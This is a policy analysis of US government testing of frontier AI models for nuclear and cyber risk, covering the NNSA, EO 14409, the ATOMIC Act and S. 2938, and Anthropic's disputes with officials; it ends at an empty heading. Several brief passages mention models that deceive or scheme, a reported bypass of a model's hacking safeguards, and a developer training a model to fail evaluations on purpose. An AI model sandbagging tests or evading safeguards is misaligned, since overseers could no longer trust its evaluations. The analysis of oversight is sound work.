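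The assignment could also be secret. Trump promised a classified annex within 90 days, by September 3, and NSM-25 also had one. If the annex assigns testing for nuclear risk to the NNSA, the agency could tell developers privately. Hiding the assignment would be slightly strange, since the White House published the same one in 2024 and the sensitive part is what the testers find. Still, the public text cannot prove that nobody has the job.

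### What the NNSA can do without an order

The NNSA's duties under NSM-25 have ended, including the deadlines and the annual assessment for the president, but the agency has not been banned from testing. A standard clause in NSPM-11 preserves any authority that the law gives an agency. The NNSA began testing Claude about six months before NSM-25, so it evidently believed it already had the authority. But an official who needed the staff for something else could now drop the work without disobeying any public instruction.

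The Department of Energy says on its AI web page that, through the NNSA, it leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. The page is undated, but the statement was already online in March 2026, more than two months before the rescission. It is good evidence of the NNSA's role under NSM-25, but because government web pages often stay online after the policies they describe have ended, it is very little evidence of the agency's role now.

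Some of the work may be continuing, judging by a remark from Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. In an interview about her nuclear testing bill, introduced in July 2026, she told the Deseret News that people in different parts of the government "are evaluating risks to highly classified information, like nuclear information". She named no agency, and by "risks to" information she may have meant leaks more than dangerous chatbots.

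The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computer systems, began a $28.4 million investment in the NNSA in December 2025. The fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* lists three projects: wildfire monitoring, a tool for assessing radiological emergencies, and systems for building and testing AI models for nuclear security. It does not give the AI project's share of the money. The NNSA had committed $7.8 million of the total, or about 27 percent, and the project was still active.

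The case for the investment says that limited infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". About ten months after Biden's deadline for developing that ability, the NNSA was still looking for money to build it. The agency could do some testing, since it had spent a year questioning Claude. But its search for money suggests that the fast, repeatable testing described in NSM-25 did not exist by the end of 2025, at least not on the scale the NNSA wanted.

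The U.S. Code's *Appropriate Scoping of Artificial Intelligence Research Within the Administration*, which came from the defense act for fiscal year 2026, limits NNSA spending on AI research, programs and computers to support for its nuclear security missions. Testing whether a chatbot helps people build nuclear bombs would probably qualify, though the law does not require it, but testing whether the chatbot helps with a virus might not. The weapons laboratories may support a wider national security AI program only if somebody outside DOE pays the full cost and the work does not interfere with their nuclear duties.

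### Executive Order 14409

Three days before he signed NSPM-11, Trump set up a new system for testing commercial models for hacking ability rather than nuclear risk. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gave the NSA and several other agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model crosses it, after consulting other officials.

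A developer can ask for that decision while it is still working on a model. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. All of this is voluntary, and Trump wrote into the order that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

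The Congressional Research Service sees possible gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer might reasonably question whether the arrangement would remain voluntary if it refused.

The NSA appears keen to use its new role. In August, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency was playing a key part in the voluntary program, although its deputy director did not say which companies had joined. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

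For nuclear risk, the main problem is that the threshold measures hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was excellent at weapons physics but mediocre at hacking. The NSA's threshold would probably still cover many of the models the NNSA most wanted to see, because a general-purpose model that is among the best at hacking is usually strong at mathematics and physics too. The order does not name the Secretary of Energy, and DOE could take part only as one of the unnamed "other agencies".

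The NNSA would still need permission to use them. The order makes access subject to confidentiality and use requirements, and a company that has agreed to hacking tests may not have agreed to nuclear ones. The schedule would also be tight, because the 30 days under Trump's order, unlike those in NSM-25, include installation time. If engineers took twelve days to install a model on a computer approved for Restricted Data, the nuclear testers would have at most eighteen left.

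### The ATOMIC Act

On July 27, about seven weeks after Trump rescinded NSM-25, Maloy and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to write the NNSA's role into law. The U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act (H.R. 9965), would direct the NNSA, through the Secretary of Energy, to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program.

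DOE's national laboratories would do the testing. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act to Strengthen AI* (2026), the labs would look for models that generate sensitive nuclear information, get around their own safeguards, deceive people, or behave unpredictably when the stakes are high. They would also help develop technical standards and plans for containing a problem.

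The bill is meant for the largest developers, and Jacobs's office says it applies only to those that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. The Deseret News reports that a developer could also qualify through the computing power it used for training. The newspaper gives the bill's threshold for advanced AI as 10^26 operations "per second", but that measures speed, and the threshold is presumably the total number of operations in a training run. A machine doing a billion billion operations per second would take about three years to reach that total.

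Covered developers would have to provide "secure access" and the technical information needed for a meaningful evaluation, with protection for their trade secrets. Jacobs's office does not say whether this includes a model's weights or a version without safeguards, both of which could greatly affect how useful the tests are. It also does not mention a fine or a ban for developers that refuse. Andrew Caprio, who works on military legislation for Maloy, told the Deseret News that the program is research and "not putting guardrails on it".

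The newspaper also reports what the bill would count as an "AI nuclear incident":

- a model generates technical help that is likely to serve someone who is unlawfully developing, acquiring or using a nuclear weapon or nuclear material;
- a model generates restricted data;
- somebody loses control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities;
- a foreign terrorist organization or foreign adversary gains unauthorized access to such a system, manipulates it or interferes with it;
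- a model schemes in connection with nuclear weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles.

The definition would cover useful help even if every fact in it was public, which is the kind of assistance that worried the government about Morland's article, and it would also cover Restricted Data that was useless to a bomb-maker. It may leave out radiological weapons, because a radioactive source stolen from a hospital may not be "nuclear material" in the bill's sense.

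The spending threshold leaves out small developers, including any that adapt an open-weight model with their own nuclear texts. Caprio responds that many smaller companies, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, train their models on the answers of larger ones, so testing the large models would in effect test the small ones. This is partly right, since a model trained mainly on another model's answers will usually know less than the original. But the copy may not refuse the same questions, and its developer can add data the original lacked.

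Under the ATOMIC Act, DOE would report to Congress within a year on the trends, capabilities and risks it had seen, recommend whether further legislation was needed, and send updates every year for the program's seven-year life. Assessments under NSM-25 went to the president, who could end them without Congress, but ending the ATOMIC Act program early would take another act of Congress.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

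Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had already introduced a much tougher bill, S. 2938, in September 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would give DOE 90 days to create a program for testing advanced AI systems, including in classified settings. Every developer of such a system would have to take part and hand over what the Secretary of Energy requested, which could include the code, training data and weights. With the weights, DOE could install a model on an isolated network without negotiating each transfer.

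Nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying, and releasing the weights for download would count as deployment. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. A developer that spent $2 billion over five years, the minimum under the ATOMIC Act, would have spent about $1.1 million a day, so the minimum fine would nearly double its AI costs. A much larger company could probably afford it.

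The ban would require developers to participate in the testing, but their models would not have to pass. A company could hand over its weights, receive a formal report that its model was dangerous, and still release the model without breaking this law. Hawley left the question of licensing for later by requiring DOE to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it annually. DOE would also have to propose options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, and those could include nationalization.

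Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that Hawley's bill, S. 2938, covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that the Secretary could change that definition only with Congress's agreement. DOE would test for many dangers, including loss of control, weaponization by foreign adversaries and threats to critical infrastructure. Help with nuclear weapons would presumably count as weaponization, but the bill does not create a separate nuclear program or name the NNSA, so DOE could comply while spending most of its effort on other risks. The ATOMIC Act is weaker on enforcement, at least as its sponsors describe it, but it would make testing for nuclear risk much harder to neglect. Both programs would last seven years.

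Neither bill appears to have moved beyond committee. Hawley's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and the ATOMIC Act is in the House Science, Space and Technology Committee, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026). Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

The annual defense bill, which Congress passes almost every year, offers another route. Last year's contained the limits on the NNSA's AI spending. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for fiscal year 2027 (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

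Salem (2026) reported in *House NDAA passes nuclear amendments, rejects Garamendi's and others* that the version of the NDAA the House Armed Services Committee passed in June would authorize $32.76 billion for the NNSA. The AI sections in an earlier draft from one of the committee's subcommittees concern the Defense Department's own software and weapons. That subcommittee does not handle nuclear forces, so the lack of a provision there for testing AI models for nuclear risk is weak evidence about the whole bill. But no public account of the bill seems to describe a program like the one in the ATOMIC Act.

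### What is voluntary, ordered or proposed

As of early December 2026, the public orders and bills put these duties on the government and on developers:

| Testing of commercial models | What the government must do | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological risk (NNSA) | Nothing under a public order since June 2026 | Nothing; cooperation is voluntary |
| National security risks generally (CAISI) | The AI Action Plan recommends testing | Nothing, unless they choose to sign an agreement |
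| Hacking (NSA) | Run a classified benchmark and offer a voluntary framework | Nothing; early access is voluntary |
| ATOMIC Act (proposed) | Test for nuclear risk through the NNSA and report to Congress | The largest would provide access and information |
| S. 2938 (proposed) | Test for many risks through DOE and report to Congress | Take part or face a ban on deployment and daily fines |

Under current federal rules, a developer can release a new model without the government testing it for nuclear risk. If the developer asks for a test, the NNSA can decline without violating any published order.

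## What reliance on the state does to a developer's evaluation capacity

If the NNSA declines to test a model, the developer can pay for some of what the agency would have supplied. A nuclear evaluation needs expert staff, test material, secure computers, people with the authority to judge the answers, and enough control over the schedule to finish before release. Money helps with each of these, but classified work also requires the government's permission.

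| Part of an evaluation | What a developer can buy | What only the government can grant |
|---|---|---|
| Expert staff | Nuclear engineers and retired weapons designers | Clearances, and access to particular secrets |
| Test material | Questions based on the open literature | Secret questions and answers, threat information, and the NNSA's risk indicators |
| Secure computers | Chips, buildings and cloud services | Authorization to put nuclear secrets on them |
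| Authority to judge answers | Opinions from people without clearances | Grades from someone who knows the secret answer and may use it |
| Control over timing | Fast tests of its own, or a later release date | A place in the NNSA's schedule |

Anthropic and OpenAI both have employees with security clearances. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in March, states that the Defense Department had cleared many of the company's employees and given the company a facility clearance, which lets a firm take part in classified work. OpenAI promised in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that researchers with clearances would advise on safety when the weapons laboratories used its models for nuclear security.

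Neither company says how many of these people know much about nuclear weapons, or whether any of them may see Restricted Data. A clearance only makes its holder eligible to see secrets at a certain level. An official still has to decide that the holder needs a particular piece of information, and an engineer cleared to install Claude for intelligence analysts has no obvious need to see a weapon design.

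Even an employee with the right access could give the company only limited help. That person could read the full results at an NNSA site, see where the model failed and suggest better prompts. Back at the company, they could tell colleagues that a release worried them but not why, leaving the colleagues to decide how much weight to give an unexplained warning.

Computing is the part of evaluation capacity that a developer can most easily buy. AWS could build the NNSA's new cloud for Restricted Data, but only the government could authorize the cloud to hold such data. Amazon, which owns AWS, also develops the Nova models, but building the cloud does not entitle it to test Nova against the data stored there.

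Money helps a developer least in getting the authority to judge answers. Even if a developer hired many retired weapons designers, none of them could lawfully confirm to an uncleared colleague that the model's answer was right. The law does not exclude private companies as such, since private contractors run the weapons laboratories. The government could in principle clear a developer's own nuclear team, approve its computers and let it write a classified test. But officials would have to approve every step and could later withdraw their approval, so the developer would be paying for an evaluation it did not control.

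A developer can delay a release to allow more time for testing, but it can't make the NNSA work faster. Suppose five developers each release a major model every three months, and the NNSA can test one model a month. The agency would receive 20 models a year and test 12. Delaying releases would not solve the problem for long, because the backlog would grow by eight models every year.

### The case for relying on the government

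The government already employs people who know how weapons work and what foreign programs have tried. No company could lawfully assemble that knowledge on its own, and allowing companies to do so would probably be a bad idea. If six developers each had 20 people with access to weapon designs, the government would have 120 more people to vet and six more computer systems to protect. A single NNSA team can also ask models from different developers the same questions and compare the answers. A developer can't easily do that, because its competitors are unlikely to give it versions of their models without safeguards.

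The developer can then concentrate on safeguards, which it understands better than the government does. Its engineers know how to train a model to refuse, build a filter that runs on millions of conversations, and investigate a suspicious account. This division of labor produced the nuclear filter.

A company still needs some expertise of its own to use what the government tells it. Suppose the NNSA reports that a new model is "somewhat more capable" than the last one. A nuclear engineer at the company could ask whether the improvement concerned theft, the production of material or weapon design, since each might need different safeguards. The NNSA might not be free to answer fully, but a company without such an engineer might not think to ask.

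Developers could keep this expertise fairly cheaply. Running OpenAI's 309 unclassified nuclear questions on a new model should cost almost nothing compared with training it. Yet OpenAI no longer publishes nuclear scores, and Anthropic says it runs no nuclear tests of its own. This may be a sensible use of staff while the NNSA tests every important model, but it leaves a developer with little ability to test models itself if the NNSA stops.

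### Anthropic's disputes with the government

Anthropic was on good terms with the government when the testing of Claude began. In August 2025 it wrote that it was still working with the NNSA on evaluations. In December it announced a multi-year partnership with DOE under the Genesis Mission and listed the nuclear filter among their past joint projects.

The relationship broke down about ten weeks later over the military's use of Claude. The Defense Department wanted permission for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to lift its bans on lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". To Anthropic's knowledge, the government had never before applied that label to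 an American company.

Nuclear testing was not part of the dispute, but DOE began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic. PBS reported that most agencies had to stop using Anthropic's products immediately and that only the Pentagon had six months, whereas Salem described the six months as applying to agencies generally. If PBS was right and testing counted as use, NNSA staff in the middle of a test would have had to stop that day.

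Anthropic sued on March 9. The defendants included DOE, which oversees the NNSA, and the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI. The company told the court that its clearances were still in place, so the government was calling Anthropic a security risk while still clearing its employees to handle classified information.

The government had relied on two statutes for the designation, and challenges under one of them can go only to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026), Rita Lin, a district judge in California, ruled for Anthropic on March 26, but the appeals court declined to block the designation on April 8. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported that Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary,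 insisted the company was still a designated risk despite a ruling in its favor.

Meanwhile, other agencies kept using Anthropic's models. By April the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview, then the company's most powerful model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reported that intelligence agencies had worked with the company to test Mythos on highly secure government computers. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) explained that the model could help civilian agencies such as DOE find weaknesses in systems like the electric grid.

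These exceptions are the best evidence that nuclear testing could have continued despite the president's order, but only modest evidence that it did. The agencies stood to gain from Mythos because it could find flaws in their own computers. A nuclear evaluation mostly warns the NNSA about someone else's product, so an official would have less reason to ask for an exception.

#### The June withdrawal

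The Commerce Department caused a second interruption on June 12, when it blocked foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from all users. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic traced the government's concern to Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

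The restrictions ended on June 30, after 18 days. A copy of the model already on an isolated NNSA network could have kept running unless somebody ordered the testers to stop, but officials or lawyers might have held up a copy still waiting for delivery. An 18-day delay, caused by a worry about hacking unrelated to nuclear weapons, would have used up more than half of a 30-day evaluation period.

#### The termination clause in NSPM-11

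In June Trump also gave agencies a standing instruction that could cause more interruptions. Section 3(b) of NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), requires agencies that run national security systems to end their contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

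The clause names no company, but it closely matches the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. In court that May, the government argued that the military could not rely on a supplier that might "pull the plug" because of its views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The clause also applies to subcontractors, so it could affect a developer whose model reaches an agency through a cloud company such as AWS. The clause might not apply to the NNSA's testing, because Anthropic describes the arrangement as a partnership, and unpaid testing may not involve a contract.

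If it does apply, the NNSA could still work under an exception. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements". The Secretary of Energy would have to report an exception in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days and could not delegate this. The NNSA could therefore keep testing the models of a company that the president had publicly attacked, but only if a member of the president's cabinet was willing to take personal responsibility for the exception.

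One-year exceptions are also poorly suited to testing, because much of a testing program's value comes from comparing successive models. The memorandum does not specify whether an agency head can renew an exception.

#### Continuity

It is not publicly known whether the NNSA still tests Claude. Anthropic's August 2025 statement is the last clear sign that it did, and neither DOE nor Anthropic seems to have announced how the department's review ended.

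An interruption in NNSA testing would be hard to notice at first, because Anthropic would keep its filter, the existing risk indicators and any guidance it had already received. But its knowledge of the danger would become less reliable with each new model, since it can infer little from an old Claude's results about one that reasons much better. If the NNSA resumed testing after missing three generations of models, it would have to assess the newest without knowing when a dangerous ability had first appeared.

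The testers also need colleagues who understand both AI and weapons, whichever company's model they are testing. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to use special hiring and pay rules for AI specialists and gave officials until early October to begin setting up a reserve of outside experts the government could call on. But the outsiders who know a model best usually work for its developer or a competitor, so if the NNSA borrowed them, it would have to guard against their interest in the result. The memorandum also allows agencies to help private companies vet their personnel through partnerships, which might ease the shortage of trusted people at developers.

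### Which developers have access

Anthropic seems to be the only developer whose nuclear testing by the NNSA is public. OpenAI has close ties to the agency's laboratories, but it has mostly described scientific work and biological testing. In January 2025 it expected its agreement with them to lead to safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), published that December, covers a biological evaluation with Los Alamos and the scientific use of OpenAI's models, but no nuclear test. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreements that support classified testing, but with CAISI rather than the NNSA. Any of these companies may have an unannounced arrangement with the NNSA.

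If access is as uneven as it looks, the testing protects the public less than the effort put into it suggests. Suppose five developers offer equally capable models, and four use NNSA guidance to build good safeguards. A person who wants help with a weapon can use the fifth. The safeguards still stop people who are careless or don't know which developer lacks them, but a serious weapons program would presumably try all five models.

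The testing can also be useful beyond one company. If the NNSA found that Claude could help with a difficult step in weapons development, it would have reason to suspect that other models of similar ability could too. It could warn their developers or ask to test their models. The agency would still have to find someone at each company whom it could lawfully tell, which is considerably easier at large developers. Anthropic began building the partnerships and obtaining the approvals for government work in 2023, while a newer company might have a model of similar ability but nobody with a clearance.

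### The government as tester, customer and regulator

The NNSA is concerned that AI could help others develop nuclear weapons, but it also wants to use AI in its own weapons work. On December 1, 2025, it asked developers, cloud companies, universities and think tanks what they could offer. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA requests info on AI capabilities in national security* (2025) reports that the request covered AI models, classified computing, preparing training data, and possible forms of partnership. ExecutiveGov's *NNSA Requests Industry Feedback on AI Capabilities for National Security* reports that the agency hoped to streamline nuclear weapons development.

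The government already had some AI for this kind of work. In August 2025 the NNSA (2025) announced that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Scientists at all three weapons laboratories share the machine, and they planned to study how plutonium ages, among other subjects.

Government scientists' use of a model in their own work might improve the government's evaluations. A weapons scientist who works with a model every day will learn more about its strengths than a visiting tester could in a week, and will probably notice if its answers contain information it shouldn't have. But scientists using a model for research have no reason to record its answers systematically or to try the questions a terrorist would ask. The government may also use a different version of the model than the public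 does. Anthropic's Claude Gov models, for example, are less likely to refuse requests involving classified documents.

The NNSA could face a conflict of interest if its laboratories spent a year building their research around a company's model and its testers then found that the next version gives dangerous help. A severe finding might delay an upgrade that the testers' colleagues want, or damage relations with a supplier that the agency would struggle to replace. There is no public evidence that the NNSA has softened a result for such reasons, and it has a strong motive to be strict, since its other work includes keeping weapons knowledge from foreign governments and terrorists.

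The developer also has a conflict of interest. A company that hopes to sell its models to DOE may hesitate to complain about a slow or badly designed test, and it may agree to testing partly because the contacts help its business. The relationship can also change quickly. Less than three months after announcing a partnership with Anthropic, DOE was a defendant in the company's lawsuit.

The Commerce Department, which imposed the June restrictions, has power over releases and also tests models through CAISI. A developer might reasonably fear that showing CAISI's testers a weakness will lead to an order against its product. The June case gives this fear some basis, because Anthropic apparently lost two models for 18 days over one reported way around a safeguard, though the report came from Amazon, not CAISI. Keeping quiet is also risky, since the department may react more harshly to a weakness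 that someone else finds first.

Heidy Khlaaf has a different worry, that these partnerships could give private companies access to sensitive government data. Companies have a reason to want it. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that developers are running short of good training data, while the national laboratories hold decades of scientific records and can produce new data by simulation. Congress has given DOE $150 million to work with industry on AI models for science. The CSIS analysis warns that each new partner gives foreign hackers another place to attack, so they might steal valuable data from a company without breaking into a laboratory.

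Testing does not require the NNSA to hand over its secrets. In the Claude pilot, the model ran on the government's computers. This is close to CSIS's recommendation to keep the most sensitive information inside the laboratories.

This answers Khlaaf's worry about testing better than her worry about the rest of the relationship. If the NNSA trained a company's model on Restricted Data to help its own designers, the modified weights would probably have to stay in the laboratories too. The company's engineers might then need access to maintain the model, and some would later return to working on the public version.

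## Who can check a result that rests on secret evidence

The government both buys and tests AI models, so outsiders have good reason to want someone to check its findings. Very few people can check the nuclear results, because judging whether the NNSA marked an answer correctly requires access to Restricted Data, and most people with that access and the right expertise work for the NNSA or its laboratories.

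### How far a finding travels

A cleared physicist might ask Claude about a difficult step in weapons development and get a correct answer. The physicist can show the question, answer and mark to a colleague with the same access, who can challenge the mark if it seems too generous. People who receive the finding later can't do this, because each recipient gets a shorter version of it.

Anthropic gets only the NNSA's high-level metrics and guidance. Its staff might learn that Claude did better than an earlier model on some broad topic, but not which answers made the difference. They do know some things the physicist doesn't, such as how they trained the model and what the public asks it. Beyond the company, most people get no account of the finding at all:

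| Who | What they can see | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA evaluators | The questions, the model's answers and the correct answers | How the developer trained the model, and whether the public uses the same version |
| The developer | The model, its training and the NNSA's high-level guidance | Whether the NNSA's questions were good and its marks correct |
| CAISI | Under NSM-25, results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed | Marks that depend on Restricted Data, unless its staff have access |
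| The White House | Under NSM-25, a yearly assessment from DOE | Individual marks, unless officials ask for them |
| Congress | What its committees request, partly in closed sessions | Tests that its members haven't heard of |
| Outside researchers | Official publications and the public version of the model | Any answer that open sources can't settle |
| The public | Official publications and news reports | Nearly everything |

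The entries for CAISI and the White House describe what Biden ordered, which may not be what they received.

### The reports that NSM-25 required

Under NSM-25, nuclear results could reach the president by two routes. One went through the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). Every agency that tested a model had to share its results with the institute within 30 days of finishing, and the institute had to report to the president at least once a year on its own tests and the results it had received. But Biden made the sharing subject to "applicable protections for classified and controlled information". If nobody at the institute had the right access, the NNSA could presumably have complied by sending a summary without the important parts.

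DOE also reported to the president through the national security adviser. Its yearly assessment had to summarize every nuclear and radiological evaluation from the previous 12 months, recommend any corrective action, and include a "concise statement regarding the adequacy of the science-based tools and methods". The last item was a good idea, since a president can't tell from a model's score whether a thorough test found nothing or a poor test missed something. The weakness was that DOE assessed its own methods, as the NNSA would write, run and mark the tests and then help report to the president on their quality.

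Biden did not require either agency to publish anything or to send these reports to Congress. DOE's first assessment was due on July 21, 2025. The second would have been due a year later, but Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026. Neither DOE nor the White House appears to have published the first assessment, released a summary, or confirmed that anyone wrote it. The AI Safety Institute's report was also due on July 21, 2025, and there seems to be no public version of it either.

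DOE may have delivered its assessment on time and kept it secret, as the memorandum allowed. It may instead have dropped the work without announcing it, since by then a new president had revoked the executive order behind the memorandum. Outsiders can't tell which happened, and that is a fairly serious defect in a reporting system, however good its reports are.

### What the published sentences support

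Without reports, the public has to rely on a few sentences from officials and from Anthropic. They are easy to read too much into.

The Department of Energy says on an undated web page that it leads "the safety testing and systematic evaluations of frontier AI models" for nuclear and radiological risk. The page refers to "models" without naming a company, which implies that the work covers more than Claude. The word "systematic" suggests a regular program of comparable tests, but the department doesn't give dates, results or the number of tests.

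In a statement to Axios for its November 2024 story on the Claude pilot, NNSA associate administrator Wendin Smith described a "national security imperative" to test whether AI can generate outputs that "could potentially represent nuclear or radiological risks". The statement is valuable because it comes from the agency and not from the company that benefits from the association. It shows that a senior official took the possibility seriously enough to want tests, but it doesn't indicate what the tests found.

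Anthropic refers to "a year of NNSA staff red teaming Claude models in a secure environment". This indicates that government employees did the testing, that it went on for about a year, and that it covered more than one model. It doesn't establish how much testing there was, since a year could mean a full-time team or two people working a few hours a week.

None of these sentences contains a finding that Claude was dangerous or that it was safe. A customer who reads that nuclear scientists have tested a model may well feel reassured without knowing the result.

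### Neither side can check the other

A developer has to take the NNSA's judgment on trust. If the agency reports that a model gives worrying help with some topic, the developer can't find out whether the testers overlooked a textbook that gives the same help. The developer can then either add safeguards that may be unnecessary or ignore a warning that may be correct.

The NNSA has to trust the developer too, because the developer supplies the copy of the model and knows how to run it. Someone must choose how long the model can reason before answering, what standing instructions it gets, which tools it can use, and whether to compress its weights to fit on fewer chips. A poor choice can make a capable model perform poorly, and the weapons scientists grading the answers might not notice because they have no other copy to compare it with.

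The two sides could easily catch many accidents of this kind without discussing anything secret. Before the secret test, the developer could send the NNSA 100 unclassified physics questions and the score its own copy of the model gets on them. If the developer's copy gets 90 right and the NNSA's gets 70, something has probably gone wrong in the installation. This check wouldn't catch a developer that had deliberately trained its model to do well on ordinary physics and badly on weapons.

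Both the developer and the NNSA might have reasons to overstate or understate a danger. A developer would usually prefer a finding that its model is safe, because a bad finding could delay a release. But some alarm can also help its business, since a model that worries nuclear scientists sounds powerful, and competitors without government connections would find strict testing requirements harder to meet. The NNSA might overstate a danger because missing one would be a grave failure, or because a danger helps justify its budget. It might also understate one because its own scientists use these companies' models.

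There is no public evidence that anyone has done this, but events are unlikely to expose it. By contrast, a weather forecaster who keeps exaggerating storms is found out within weeks. If the NNSA wrongly clears a model, probably nobody builds a bomb anyway, because the people who want one still lack plutonium. If it wrongly finds a model dangerous and the developer adds a filter, nobody builds a bomb then either. Since no bomb is likely to follow either a good or a bad evaluation, someone has to check the evaluation itself.

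### The unpublished framework for cyber testing

The government's new system for testing hacking ability has a similar problem, and the debate about it has been much more public. The White House classified the benchmark for hacking ability in Executive Order 14409. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the threshold for covering a model is also classified, but the order does not classify the voluntary framework for early access to models. An official still said the government was not going to "broadcast" things "to everyone" just because they were unclassified.

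Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended a meeting on August 4 to review the current draft of the framework. People briefed on the draft told Axios that it requires high-security storage for the models and detailed logs of who uses them, and that officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they will release. Keeping logs and submitting near-final versions are both sensible. Logs give a later investigator something to inspect, and testing a nearly finished model makes it more likely that the government tests what the public will use.

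The framework also leaves out open models, even though outsiders could check the developer's side of a test most easily with these models. Anyone can download the weights and confirm that the government had the same ones.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed four requests for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on September 1. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argues that the order classifies only the benchmarking method, and that the government can hardly treat the framework as secret after sharing it with private companies. Nine days later, the White House still hadn't published it, according to CBS News (2026).

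The government then released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of them blacked out and learned little except that two White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that by November the administration had declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group. If a lawsuit can't quickly obtain an apparently unclassified policy, a records request is unlikely to produce much about a classified nuclear test.

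CAISI's reports have also become harder to get. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal story that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. CAISI's previously published evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had revealed security weaknesses that businesses could then avoid.

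#### The case for secrecy

Trump gave no reason in the order for classifying the benchmark. Hickok (2026) criticizes the policy in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but also gives a good reason for secrecy, which is that a public benchmark would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. A developer could also train its model on published questions, or train it to fail them to avoid the government's attention.

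The argument for secrecy is stronger for nuclear weapons, because the test questions alone could reveal secrets and no software update can fix a leaked weapon design.

These are reasons to hide questions, answers and perhaps thresholds, but not to hide how many models the government has tested, how long it keeps the copies, who may use them, or what it does after a bad result. Hickok points out that regulators of drugs and vehicles publish their criteria and keep records that courts and outside experts can eventually review. The comparison is a little unfair, since publishing a drug trial doesn't make the drug more dangerous, but it works much better for the rules of a testing program than for the test itself.

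#### One agency as author and examiner

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider has the expertise to catch errors. The developer may not be able to catch them either. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the NSA can assess a model whether or not its developer agrees, and that the government will share these assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

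The NSA's director must consult several other officials, and Axios' sources expected the reviews to involve more than one agency. Control is therefore a bit less concentrated than the objection suggests, although everyone consulted works for the same president. The NNSA has at least as much control over testing AI models for nuclear risk. It has the experts, the secret answers and the computers, and since June no public order has required it to consult anyone.

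### Cleared outsiders

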